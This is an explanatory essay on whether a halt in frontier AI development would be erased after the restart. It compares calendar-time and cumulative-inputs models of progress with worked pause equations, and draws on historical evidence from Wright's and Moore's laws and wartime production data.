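# Is an AI pause later erased? Cumulative-inputs and calendar-time models of progress after a halt

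## What would it mean for an AI pause to be erased?

An AI pause is a period in which developers stop advancing the most capable AI systems. Depending on the rule, it might also stop companies from selling existing models, running small experiments or ordering chips. People have proposed pauses of various lengths since 2023, mostly to give safety research and governments time to catch up. Critics have objected from the start that developers would make up the lost ground soon after the restart, so the pause would gain little or no time.

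Suppose that every frontier AI company stops work on more capable systems on 1 January 2027 and resumes on 1 January 2028. Suppose also that, without the pause, an AI system that can carry out a month-long software project by itself would have arrived on 1 January 2030. With the pause, that system might arrive on 1 January 2031, and everything after it would come a year late as well. Or developers might catch up during 2028 and 2029 and still deliver it on 1 January 2030, in which case the pause would have been erased.

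A milestone's delay is the number of months by which a capability arrives later than it would have without the pause. A pause counts as erased when the delay shrinks to nearly zero for milestones due after the halt. If the system in the example came four months late, developers would have erased two thirds of the pause. The definition leaves out milestones due during the halt because nobody can erase their delay. A capability due in July 2027 cannot arrive before January 2028, so it comes at least six months late however fast progress is after the restart.

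### Compute, methods and the logarithmic scale

Developers improve frontier models, the most capable AI systems at a given date, by using more computation and better methods. Training compute is the number of calculations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that a training run of 10^27 FLOP would take a standard laptop 30 million years.

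Algorithmic progress means finding methods that reach the same capability with less compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates that it reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 3.5 each year, so a capability that took 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP one year takes about 10^26 the next. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, so it reflects both larger training runs and better methods.

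Anything that grows by a constant factor each year has a constant doubling time, which is a little under seven months for methods that improve 3.5-fold a year. Josh You of the research organisation Epoch AI told Transformer that releasing a model a hundred times larger every three years would take a fivefold increase in training compute every year, which he thought ambitious but perhaps feasible. Multiplied together, fivefold growth in compute and 3.5-fold improvement in methods would make effective compute grow 17.5 times a year, or nearly 94,000 times in four years.

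On an ordinary chart of those four years, the first three would be squashed into the bottom six per cent. Researchers therefore draw such trends on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal multiplications, so the step from 10 to 100 is as tall as the step from 100 to 1,000. Steady exponential growth then appears as a straight line. The scale also suits the relationship between compute and capability. The ChinaTalk newsletter article *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes each step up in capability as taking multiplicatively more compute.

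On such a chart, the horizontal distance between the lines with and without the pause is the delay in months, and the vertical distance is the gap in capability, or in whatever input the chart tracks. The slope of the line converts one into the other. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a developer with half as much compute as its rival is about five months behind.

### Two models and four curves

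*Cruxes for overhang*, an essay by Zach Stein-Perlman for the AI research group AI Impacts, states the dispute most plainly. Overhang is unused capacity, above all compute, that would let developers advance quickly once they are allowed to. Stein-Perlman asks what happens if a leading laboratory stops doing bigger training runs for a while and then starts again, and he offers two deliberately simplified answers. One is that progress has an underlying curve, and laboratories return to it when the pause ends. The other is that progress resumes at its old rate, so a pause of length *t* sets capabilities back by *t*.

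In the calendar-time model, a pause is erased. Capability returns to its old trend line because whatever drives it kept growing with time during the pause. The view that a pause is not erased follows most naturally from the cumulative-inputs model, in which capability depends on the total research effort and compute used so far. A pause leaves a gap in that total, and developers have to restart from where they stopped.

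Stein-Perlman sketches the possible outcomes as four curves over time, with the vertical axis standing for either the size of the largest training run or capability. The red curve, for a world with no pause, rises without interruption. The other three go flat when the pause begins and rise again when it ends. The purple curve, for full catch-up, then rises steeply until it nearly rejoins the red one. The green curve rises at the old rate and stays behind by the length of the pause. The blue curve, for some catch-up, runs between the purple and green ones. The sketch contains no data and doesn't show which outcome is likely.

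He thinks the truth is "somewhere in the middle" but says he does not know where. He thinks the answer depends partly on how much weaker than GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, a model trained with the same compute in 2018 would have been. Knowing this would separate what compute contributes from what the methods of the day contribute. He thinks it also depends on whether a laboratory could jump straight to a much larger run, say 10^28 FLOP, without wasting most of the compute. If it could not, a stock of idle chips would be less useful at the restart than it looks.

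On that second point, Stein-Perlman leans against full catch-up. He argues that a run of 10^28 FLOP would go better if the laboratory had done one of 10^27 a year earlier, and a pause would prevent that earlier run. AI progress also leads to further progress by bringing in revenue, investors and talented staff, producing tools that speed up research, and yielding useful data from users. A halt at least partly interrupts all of these. He gives reasoning but no measurements, so his argument bears on the direction of the answer more than on its size.

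The choice of model matters for a pause by a single company as well as for an industry-wide halt. A leading laboratory that pauses while its rivals continue loses its lead if progress resumes at the old rate, but it regains most of that lead if laboratories can return to an underlying curve of progress.

The calendar-time model uses the date as a proxy for causes of progress that a pause doesn't affect. During the halt, chip makers keep designing faster chips, builders finish data centres, and researchers the rule doesn't cover publish better methods. Customers also keep paying. Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that companies could stop building anything more powerful tomorrow and people could still use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini exactly as they do today.

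The same industry could follow either model, depending on what the rule stops. A ban on very large training runs would not stop most of the processes that the calendar-time model relies on, but a rule that also froze chip production and research would. A rule that only delays the release of finished models is barely a pause, because laboratories keep learning from training them.

### Three outcomes under one word

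People who say that developers would "catch up" or "make up the time" after a pause may mean any of three outcomes. Later milestones could arrive when they would have without a pause. The gap between the best existing system and the one that would have existed could close. Or progress could just be faster for a while than it was before the pause.

While the trend is a straight line on a logarithmic chart, the gap between the paused and unpaused paths closes exactly when milestones return to their original dates. If the trend bends, the gap can close even though earlier milestones arrived late. Suppose that, even without a pause, progress would have levelled off in 2030 because developers ran short of electricity or money. An industry running a year behind at the old rate would reach the same plateau in 2031 and close the gap without ever speeding up, but it would have reached every milestone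 below the plateau a year late. Test scores can also make a gap appear to close, since two systems that both score 100% look equal on the test even if their abilities differ.

Faster growth after the restart is not enough to show that the pause has been erased, because the blue curve also has it. An industry could grow unusually fast for its first six months back, return to its old rate, and remain half a year behind permanently. Whether such a burst is dangerous is a separate question from whether it erases the delay.

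Delays can also be longer for more demanding milestones. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* uses the time horizon, a measure devised by the evaluation organisation METR. It is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. As an illustration, the paper uses OpenAI's forecasts of its own compute spending, which imply slower growth than in the past. In that projection, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and the delays are longer for more demanding milestones. The paper models a slowdown with no restart, but its projection suggests that a pause could also delay different milestones by different amounts.

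The question of erasure arises only if the pause ends. If a rule is stable and nobody can evade it, AI Impacts notes, what laboratories would do without it does not matter. Each day of the pause then adds a day of delay. But rules expire, governments repeal them, courts strike them down, and companies may move abroad or train in secret. A limit may also lift because developers have met the condition attached to it, which is how its designers would want it to end.

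### From the 2023 letter to the 2026 one

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technology, published an open letter calling for an "immediate pause" of six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 1,100 people signed it early on, including Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, according to ITPro's *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development*. That autumn the Center for Effective Altruism hosted an online debate on pausing. *Pause For Thought*, by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, summarises the debate and is a good record of how the objection stood at the time.

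Alexander reports that nobody in the debate defended the plain six-month pause, although many participants had signed the letter. Some thought it would stop nothing because companies needed more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway. The other objection was compute overhang. AI advances through better methods and through cheaper, faster hardware. A pause might slow progress on methods very slightly, since researchers would have fewer big models to test them on, but it would not slow hardware progress. When the pause ended, companies would rush to use six months of hardware improvements at once, and AI would advance in "one giant jump" instead of gradually.

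This is the calendar-time model, with the chip industry setting the pace of progress. Of its two assumptions about what a pause leaves untouched, the one about methods is more doubtful, because it requires researchers to learn nearly as much without building the next big model. Stein-Perlman calls the general claim, that slowing AI creates an overhang and faster progress later, "far too strong". It clearly fails for measures that slow the spread of ideas or make compute more expensive. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, a post that looks for precedents, acknowledges at the outset that nobody knows whether very rapid growth would follow a pause. Most of the debaters agreed that any pause would be temporary.

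The question of an AI pause came back in July 2026, when employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta released *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement with 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing it. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and slightly vague. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement.

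Two months later Anthropic's chief executive went further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. In 2023 a pause had made little sense to him, because models were too weak to teach anyone much about the dangers and he could not see what people would have done with the time. Now he thought that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. A one-year halt would delay reaching those levels only if progress did not fully catch up after the restart, or if models would have reached them during the halt. Amodei proposes pacing, which he distinguishes from halting, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

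The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has since estimated how the length of a stop differs from the delay it causes. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports the results. In the group's model, delaying a pretraining run (the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of data) by six weeks while all other research continues would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, roughly a twentieth of the six weeks. Barring each new model from AI research for its first 14 days, throughout the period of rapid automation, would have a larger effect. It would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

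These estimates come from a model with wide uncertainty and a group that favours pausing AI research and development altogether, and Lifland himself thinks the estimate of two to three days is slightly too low. The contrast arises because research continues during the pretraining delay, while the waiting period holds back the models that do the research.

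## What does each model predict after a restart?

The AI Futures Project estimates that a six-week delay in pretraining delays progress by only two or three days, so a halt can cause a delay much shorter than the halt itself. For a halt of all frontier development, simple algebra gives the delay under each model. Suppose the pause begins at month 0 and lasts d months. If developers would have reached a milestone at month t0 without the pause, and reach it at month tp with the pause, the delay is tp − t0 months.

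In the calendar-time model capability depends on the date alone, and any milestone due after the restart keeps its old date:

tp = t0

Forecasters use the calendar-time model whenever they extend a trend line plotted against dates. One example, as the AI Futures Project points out in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), is METR's simplest forecast, which assumes that time horizons grow exponentially in calendar time and leaves out any change in the growth of compute or staff. Forecasters can't use it to work out the effect of a pause, because its only input is the date, which keeps advancing during a pause.

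### Adding up past research

In the cumulative-inputs model, capability depends on the research already done. Research capacity is how fast the available compute and staff can do research at a given level of AI capability. Developers reach a milestone when the capacity they have used, added up month by month, reaches a set total.

Suppose capacity doubles every year and a milestone needs 31 units of research, where one unit is what developers would do in the first year. Without a pause, they do 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 units in successive years and reach the milestone at month 60.

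Now suppose developers stop for the first year while chips keep arriving and laboratories keep hiring. They miss the first unit but do 2, 4, 8 and 16 units in the next four years. At month 60 they have done 30 of the 31 units they need. By then a unit takes about half a month, so the year-long pause delays the milestone only from month 60 to month 60.5.

If developers had also stopped adding chips and staff, they would restart with the capacity they had at month 0. They would do 1, 2, 4 and 8 units in years two to five, 15 in all, and would need all of year six for the other 16. The milestone would arrive at month 72, a year late.

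Both versions are cumulative-inputs models. They differ only in whether capacity grew during the year when nobody could use it.

### Jones's law of ideas

A fixed amount of research per milestone may look like a convenient assumption, but it follows from a law that economists use for research of all kinds. The economist Charles Jones proposed it in 1995:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−b) × E^L

Here A is the level of technology. For AI it usually means the efficiency of methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines this as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability. It reports that better methods cut the training compute needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so A rose 700-fold by that measure.

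dA/dt is the speed at which A rises, and ∝ means "is proportional to". E is the research input, such as the compute spent on experiments. The exponent L sets how much research speeds up when E increases. If L is 1/2, developers have to quadruple E to double the speed. The exponent b sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. If b is 1, each doubling of A takes twice as much research as the one before, and if b is 2, four times as much.

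To see that this is a cumulative-inputs model, move everything containing A to the left:

A^(b−1) dA ∝ E^L dt

Adding up both sides over time gives A^b/b on the left, so A^b rises in proportion to the sum of E^L over all the months of research. E^L is therefore the research capacity, and its sum is the stock. Each level of A corresponds to one size of the stock, regardless of when the research took place.

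If E grows exponentially, E^L does too, at L times the rate. The stock eventually grows at that same rate, and A grows at L/b times the rate of E. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* uses this relation to get from growth in experimental compute to growth in the quality of methods. The ratio L/b is called the returns to research, or r. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate* explains that if r is below one, doubling cumulative inputs less than doubles the output.

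Researchers disagree a good deal about r. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* attributes this to a lack of strong evidence, since past estimates have relied on flawed data and models, including Jones's. The law is still the usual starting point, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses it with research capacity as the input. The disagreement doesn't affect the pause formulas below, because neither b nor r appears in them. These parameters determine how much the methods improve for a given amount of research, while the delay in months depends on how fast capacity grows and how much of that growth continues during the halt.

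### The pause equation

Let capacity be R0 at month 0 and let it grow at rate g, so that at month t it is R0 e^(gt). If it doubles every year, g is ln 2/12, or about 0.058 a month. Without a pause, the research done between month 0 and month t0 is

(R0/g) × (e^(g t0) − 1)

This is the amount the milestone needs. Research from before month 0 is the same with and without the pause, so it drops out.

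Take the case where inputs freeze. Research starts again at month d with capacity R0, and by month tp developers have done (R0/g) × (e^(g(tp − d)) − 1). Setting this equal to the amount needed gives

tp = t0 + d

Every later milestone comes late by the full length of the pause, however far off it is.

If inputs grow throughout, capacity stays on its old curve but nobody uses it between month 0 and month d. From month d to month tp developers do (R0/g) × (e^(g tp) − e^(g d)). Setting that equal to the amount needed gives

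e^(g tp) = e^(g t0) + e^(g d) − 1

This is the pause equation from *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), in which Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, studies rules for slowing a frontier laboratory. Gan lets the pause begin at any date, and the equation above counts months from that date. The model's prediction for a milestone therefore depends on how long after the start of the pause it was due.

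In Gan's scenario, compute doubles every six months and L is 1/2, so capacity doubles every year. Gan's numbers are illustrative, but the compute growth is close to an estimate, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, that the supply of chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. With L at 1/2, capacity would then double every 14 months.

The last two terms, e^(g d) − 1, represent the research that developers skipped. That amount is fixed, while e^(g t0) keeps growing, so the skipped research matters less and less. For milestones well after the restart, the delay roughly halves with each further doubling of capacity.

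Gan also derives how much faster the laboratory progresses at a given capability level after the restart than it would have without the pause. The factor is 1 + (e^(g d) − 1)/e^(g t0). After a 12-month pause with yearly doubling, the laboratory restarts at twice its old speed. It passes the level it would otherwise have reached at month 18 about 35 per cent faster, and the month-60 level only 3 per cent faster. This faster progress makes up the lost time, most of it early on.

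The algebra can be checked against an example in a companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), in which a leading laboratory halts for 36 months and reaches a milestone at month 39.6 instead of month 18. The equation gives the same date. Research that would have taken 18 months takes 3.6 months after the restart because capacity doubles three times during the halt. Both papers use the same model, so their agreement confirms the arithmetic but adds no evidence about AI.

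The companion paper uses the same effect to study a rival that cheats on a joint pause. In its scenario, the follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up with a halted leader if it cheated on the first day, but 5.7 months if it waited two years. The capability gap is the same in both cases because neither side advances during the pause, but after two years the follower has more compute to close it.

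### When only part of the growth continues

Real pauses would probably fall between the two cases. A rule might let chip deliveries continue while investors hold back, or stop hiring while data centres go up as planned. Let k be the share of normal growth that continues during the halt, so that k = 1 is Gan's case and k = 0 is the frozen case. The general formula extends Gan's equation but is not Gan's own result, and it assumes that growth returns to its old rate at the restart.

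During the halt capacity grows at rate kg, so at the restart it is R0 e^(kgd). An industry that never paused would have had that capacity at month kd. The date is now month d, so capacity runs (1 − k)d months behind its old curve, and it stays that far behind because both curves then grow at the same rate. At any month t after the restart it is R0 e^(g(t − (1−k)d)). Adding it up from month d to month tp, and setting the sum equal to the amount needed, gives

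e^(g(tp − (1−k)d)) = e^(g t0) + e^(kgd) − 1

With k = 1 this is Gan's equation, and with k = 0 it reduces to tp = t0 + d. For milestones far in the future, the last two terms become negligible beside e^(g t0), and what remains is

long-run delay = (1 − k)d

A 12-month pause with half of the growth kept ends up costing six months, and one with three quarters kept costs three.

The table gives arrival dates, in months from the start of a 12-month pause. Capacity doubles every 12 months except in the last row.

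| | Due at month 18 | Due at month 36 | Due at month 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar-time model | 18 | 36 | 60 |
| Cumulative inputs, k = 1 | 23.2 | 38.0 | 60.5 |
| Cumulative inputs, k = 1/2 | 26.4 | 42.9 | 66.2 |
| Cumulative inputs, k = 0 | 30 | 48 | 72 |
| Cumulative inputs, k = 1, capacity doubling every 36 months | 26.8 | 42.3 | 64.1 |

If all growth is kept, the milestone due six months after the restart still comes more than five months late, and the one due four years after comes about two weeks late. If half is kept, the delays are 8.4, 6.9 and 6.2 months, shrinking towards six months but never below it.

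k is an average over different inputs. In an appendix, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* combines experimental compute and researchers into one input, each with its own weight. If researchers had a weight of 0.3, both inputs normally grew at the same rate, and a pause stopped hiring but not chip deliveries, then k would be 0.7 and a one-year pause would leave a permanent delay of 3.6 months. The weight is only an example, but it shows that the delay depends on which inputs keep growing.

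### Why fast growth erases a pause

The table's second row uses only the cumulative-inputs model, in which capability depends strictly on the total of past research. A pause permanently reduces that total, but its effect still fades away because most of an exponentially growing total is recent. If capacity has long doubled every year, half of all the research ever done dates from the last 12 months. Five years after a one-year pause, the missing research is a few per cent of the total, an amount developers by then add in a couple of weeks.

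The effect weakens if growth is slower. When capacity doubles every 36 months, only about a fifth of the stock dates from the last year. The milestone due at month 60 comes four months late, even though every input kept growing throughout the halt. The delay drops below one month only for milestones due more than eleven years after the pause began. Capacity would grow this slowly if compute doubled only every 18 months with L at 1/2, or if compute still doubled every six months but L were 1/6.

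*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies the same kind of law to technology across the whole economy. It sets L at 3/4 and assumes research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year, so capacity grows by about 3 per cent. At those rates, if the world's researchers stopped work for a year, a discovery due five years after the stoppage began would come more than ten months late, even if universities and companies kept hiring throughout. At AI's growth rates, the delay would be about half a month.

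Someone who accepts that capability depends on cumulative research can still expect a pause to be erased, but only if they also believe that inputs keep growing during the halt and that they grow fast. Gan's model assumes that inputs keep growing, since compute grows at a fixed rate whatever the laboratory or the regulator does. Gan lists this among the limits of the analysis.

### Training compute as a direct input

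The stock of research explains how good the methods are. Capability also depends on training compute, for which the past matters less. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* models the time horizon as a function of effective compute. Methods build up over years, but training compute is the number of calculations developers can afford for the current run, regardless of whether last year's chips did any training.

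If chips keep arriving during a pause, training compute can therefore return immediately to its old curve at the restart, and only the methods are behind. In the earlier example, training compute grows fivefold a year and methods improve 3.5-fold. Assume also that research capacity doubles every year, including during the pause. At the restart the methods are one year behind, so effective compute is short by a factor of 3.5. Effective compute normally grows 17.5-fold a year, so this shortfall is about five months of progress. By the same calculation, a milestone due at month 18 comes less than three months late, compared with 5.2 months based on the stock of research alone. If chips had stopped arriving, training compute would also be a year behind, and the delay would again be a full year.

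This makes the restart look easy, but it depends on developers getting the full benefit of a training run much larger than any they have done, and AI Impacts doubts they would.

### When AI speeds up its own research

Many people expect AI to do more and more of the research on its successors. A pause would then interrupt a self-reinforcing process, but the formula for the case with all growth kept stays the same, provided that the boost to research depends only on how capable the AI is.

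Gan writes the speed of progress as a product. With F for capability,

dF/dt = φ(F) × research capacity

where φ(F) is research productivity, the amount by which an AI of capability F speeds up research for a given amount of compute. It can be almost any function as long as it is positive. Dividing both sides by φ(F) puts everything about capability on the left and everything about the date on the right:

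dF/φ(F) = research capacity × dt

Each step in capability again requires a fixed amount of research capacity, whether developers take it before or after a pause. A more capable AI reduces the amount that later steps require, but the total for a milestone is the sum of the amounts for the steps leading up to it. That total is therefore still fixed, as in the earlier derivation, and the pause equation follows as before. Jones's law is the special case in which φ is A^(1−b).

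Gan's scenario starts when AI automates coding and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. For the same compute, research is ten times as fast at the end as at the beginning. Without a pause, the scenario takes 18 months, and the second half of the progress takes only the last three. With a 12-month pause at the start, it ends at month 23.2, as in the table.

Acceleration does change when each milestone is due. In this scenario, all the milestones people worry about are due within 18 months, when delays are still long. The halfway point comes six months late and the end more than five months late. Under the equation, the delay would shrink to almost nothing for milestones due at month 60, but the scenario has none left by then. A pause shortly before a rapid acceleration therefore delays these milestones by a good part of its own length, even when every input keeps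 growing.

It is unclear whether such an acceleration is close. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration, with other inputs held fixed, if each point gained on Epoch AI's capabilities index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain per point has been 9 per cent since coding agents arrived, with signs that it is rising.

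### Where the formulas fail

If AI's contribution to research depends on compute and capability jointly, the model can't be split into a function of capability multiplied by a function of the date, and one has to simulate the pause step by step. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, research consists of many tasks, and AI can do only those within its capability. Extra compute helps little if AI can do few of the tasks, and a capable AI helps little without enough compute to run it.

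A bigger problem is that the growth of inputs may itself depend on capability, because better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as a second set of feedback loops, alongside the one through research. They expect loops running through the whole economy to be slow, but they think it self-evident that the same process is already at work inside AI companies. If so, a halt in capability holds back compute even under a rule that doesn't restrict chips. Old models still earn money, so inputs keep growing, but they may grow less than new models would have allowed. The shortfall can keep widening after the restart, since a company behind on capability earns less and buys fewer chips than it otherwise would. Growth kept is then no longer a fixed number for the pause, and a delay calculated with k = 1 is too short.

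The formulas also fail when skills are lost, because in them the stock of research can only grow. During a long halt, teams break up and people forget what they never wrote down.

The delay from a one-off loss of knowledge fades, as the delay from the pause itself does, but a permanent slowdown in research causes a lasting delay. If a pause destroyed a quarter of the accumulated knowledge while all inputs kept growing, the milestone due at month 18 would come 6.3 months late instead of 5.2, and the one due at month 60 would be less than three weeks late, because developers would relearn the lost part quickly with their larger capacity. If instead the pause left research running 20 per cent slower for good, perhaps because the best people had moved to other fields, the milestone due at month 60 would come about four months late, and so would every milestone after it.

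The formulas also let developers go as fast as their capacity allows. They leave out steps that take a fixed time, such as a training run that lasts months or a lesson that developers can learn only from a finished model. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* acknowledges that its theory treats these steps as instantaneous. If such steps set the pace, doubling capacity will not double speed after the restart, and the delays in the row for k = 1 are too short. Developers may also choose to put a smaller share of their compute into research than before the pause, and then the delay can last no matter how fast the inputs have grown.

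## Why can past trends not say which model is right?

The calendar-time and cumulative-inputs models make different predictions about progress after a halt, but the same predictions for an industry that has never halted. Suppose research capacity has doubled every year since the field began, so the stock of past research has too, and capability has grown exponentially. On a logarithmic scale, capability then follows a straight line whether it is plotted against the date or against the logarithm of the stock, because the logarithm of the stock rises by the same amount each year. Both lines fit equally well, and more years of the same growth would not help to tell the models apart.

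Statisticians call it an identification problem when several explanations fit the data equally well, so the data can't show which is right. METR's trend of time horizons against release dates has this problem. Economists faced it decades ago when they argued over why manufactured goods get cheaper, and a few eventually found a way around it.

### Cost as a function of output or of the date

In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright proposed that aeroplanes get cheaper to make as the number already made goes up. In Wright's law, the cost of a unit, y, is a power of cumulative production, x, which is the number of units made so far:

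y = B x^(−w)

B is a constant, and w sets how steeply the cost falls. If w is 1/3, each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by about a fifth. The usual explanation is that workers and managers learn by doing, so cumulative production is a rough measure of how much they have learned.

Moore's law started as a remark about computer chips by Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, in 1965. In its general form, the cost of any technology falls exponentially with time, t:

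y = B e^(−mt)

Here m is the rate of decline, and production does not appear. Wright's law is the manufacturing counterpart of the cumulative-inputs model, and Moore's law is the counterpart of the calendar-time model.

Devendra Sahal, a political scientist, pointed out in 1979 that the two laws coincide whenever cumulative production grows exponentially, at some rate g:

x = A e^(gt)

Solving this for the date gives t = ln(x/A)/g. Putting that into Moore's law gives

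y = B (x/A)^(−m/g)

which is Wright's law with w = m/g.

Suppose that every two years the cumulative production of some component doubles and its cost falls by a fifth. An analyst with only dates and prices would conclude that the cost falls by about 11 per cent a year, while one with only production figures and prices would find Wright's law with w at about a third. They would forecast the same cost for next year and the year after. If the factories then shut for two years, the first analyst would expect the component to be a fifth cheaper when they reopened and the second would expect no change, but the earlier record would not favour either forecast.

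### Sixty-two technologies and a near tie

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested the two laws on 62 technologies, mostly chemicals, hardware and energy. The data covered each technology's yearly production and inflation-adjusted unit cost over 10 to 39 years.

They tested the laws by hindcasting, which means forecasting events that have already happened. They took an earlier year, fitted each law to the data up to that point, and compared its forecast for a later year with the actual cost. Repeating this for every usable pair of years, every technology and five candidate laws gave them 37,745 errors to compare. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind, and the difference only just approached statistical significance. The errors varied far more between technologies than between laws.

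Sahal's algebra explains the near tie. In almost every case cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially, and the w that Nagy and colleagues measured for each technology was close to m/g, so the two laws gave nearly the same forecasts. The researchers' database did not contain enough technologies whose production grew non-exponentially to tell the laws apart.

Fitting one equation that includes both explanations does not solve the problem either. Nagy and colleagues tried such an equation, proposed by the economist William Nordhaus, with one term for the date and one for cumulative production. It fitted past data well but forecast so erratically that they dropped it from the comparison. When two variables rise together, the equation can attribute most of the progress to either one and fit almost equally well, so small random variations in the data determine how much it attributes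 to each.

The long-run history of computing weakly favours Wright's law. Computing has improved faster than exponentially over long periods, so a constant rate of decline in cost, as in Moore's law, is probably a good description only over short spans. But this evidence comes from long records, and a change in the rate of growth is a much weaker test than a stop.

The choice of technologies also matters for studying pauses. Nordhaus warned in Scientific American's *Moore's Law Found to Apply to Evolution of Technologies Beyond Transistors* that such data cover only technologies that survived in the market. Nagy and colleagues also required at least ten years of figures with no year missing, which would probably have excluded a product that factories stopped making for several years. Data on such a product could have helped distinguish between the laws.

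### Separating time from experience in wartime production

A second difficulty is that falling costs can also raise production, because cheaper goods sell better. Suppose a product's cost falls by about 10 per cent a year for reasons unrelated to how much is made, demand grows by 5 per cent a year on its own, and each 1 per cent off the price adds 1 per cent to sales. Production then grows by about 15 per cent a year. An analyst who fits Wright's law will find that cost falls by 37 per cent with each doubling of output, although output has no effect on cost. AI has a similar loop through revenue.

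Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022), in *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*, studied American military production during the Second World War, when neither difficulty was severe. Military needs determined demand. In 1940 the government had twelve criteria for placing contracts, including price. By March 1942 it had dropped price and kept only three: fast delivery, saving the best factories for the hardest jobs, and preferring firms that needed little extra machinery.

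Production also stopped growing exponentially. It rose sharply, levelled off and fell as the needs of the armed forces changed, so cumulative production tracked the calendar less closely. Ford began making its M-20 armoured car in May 1943 and output peaked at 400 a month that September. By the following spring output had dropped sharply, yet the labour hours needed per car kept falling.

Ordinary ups and downs in output are not enough to tell the two models apart, because cumulative production is a sum, and sums smooth out fluctuations. Only a large and lasting change in output makes the total depart from a steady trend. In one Air Force series from 1942 and 1943, when growth was still roughly exponential, monthly growth in cumulative production varied only about a seventh as much as monthly growth in production.

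The 2020 working paper by Lafond and colleagues describes three sets of records. The first gives the man-hours needed per unit each month for 152 aircraft, ships, vehicles and other products, some of them from Ford's archives. The second gives an early and a late unit cost for 523 military products, taken from a formerly classified handbook in the US National Archives. The third consists of price indices for branches of the War Department, seven of which went into the main estimates.

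Their main equation compares changes rather than levels:

change in log cost = α + β × change in log cumulative production

The constant α is the part of each month's change that doesn't depend on how much the factory makes, and β measures the effect of experience. In the man-hours data, labour per unit fell by 6.6 per cent in an average month. Time, measured by the constant, accounts for 2.2 points of that, or a third, and experience accounts for the rest.

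| Records used by Lafond and colleagues | Average monthly fall | Share due to time |
|---|---|---|
| Man-hours per unit, 152 series | 6.6% | 33% |
| Unit cost, 523 products | 0.8% | 60% |
| Contract prices, 7 branches | 0.8% | 54% |

Lafond and colleagues conclude that time and experience matter in roughly similar proportions. On this evidence, Wright's and Moore's laws are each about half right, which is similar to Stein-Perlman's guess that the truth about AI pauses lies somewhere in the middle.

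The split is approximate. The man-hours result held up under most of the alternative methods tried. In the contract-price data, the effect of experience disappeared once each branch could have its own time trend, although the margin of error was too wide to rule out the original estimate. The split also depends on guesses about how much of each product factories had made before the war, but time accounted for no more than about 70 per cent across a wide range of plausible guesses. Individual products varied a great deal, and Lafond and colleagues advise checking a product's own history before relying on the average.

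### From aircraft to AI

If AI behaved like an average wartime product, a pause would be only partly erased. Suppose a product's cost falls at a steady rate, half because of time and half because of experience. Production stops for a year, then restarts at its old level and grows at its old rate. At the restart, the cost reduction from time is on schedule but the reduction from experience is a year behind, so the product runs six months late from then on. The cumulative-inputs model gives the same long-run delay when half of the inputs' growth continues during the halt.

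There are good reasons not to apply that figure to AI. Unit cost is what a factory spends to make one unit of a given product. Its nearest equivalent in AI is the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability, which falls with algorithmic progress. A frontier model's capability is more like a performance record than a cost, and it also depends on how much developers can spend on a single training run.

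War factories mostly made fixed designs in large numbers, whereas AI companies keep replacing theirs. Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, studied performance instead of cost in 28 fields of technology. Performance followed the date closely and the number of patents only weakly. They conclude that experience curves may suit a single design in one factory, while Moore's law better describes progress across many designs. This seems to favour the calendar-time model for AI. But they also extend Sahal's relation to any measure of effort, so if effort in a field has grown exponentially, performance should fit the date well even if effort alone drives progress. The weak link with patents may only mean that patents are a poor measure of effort.

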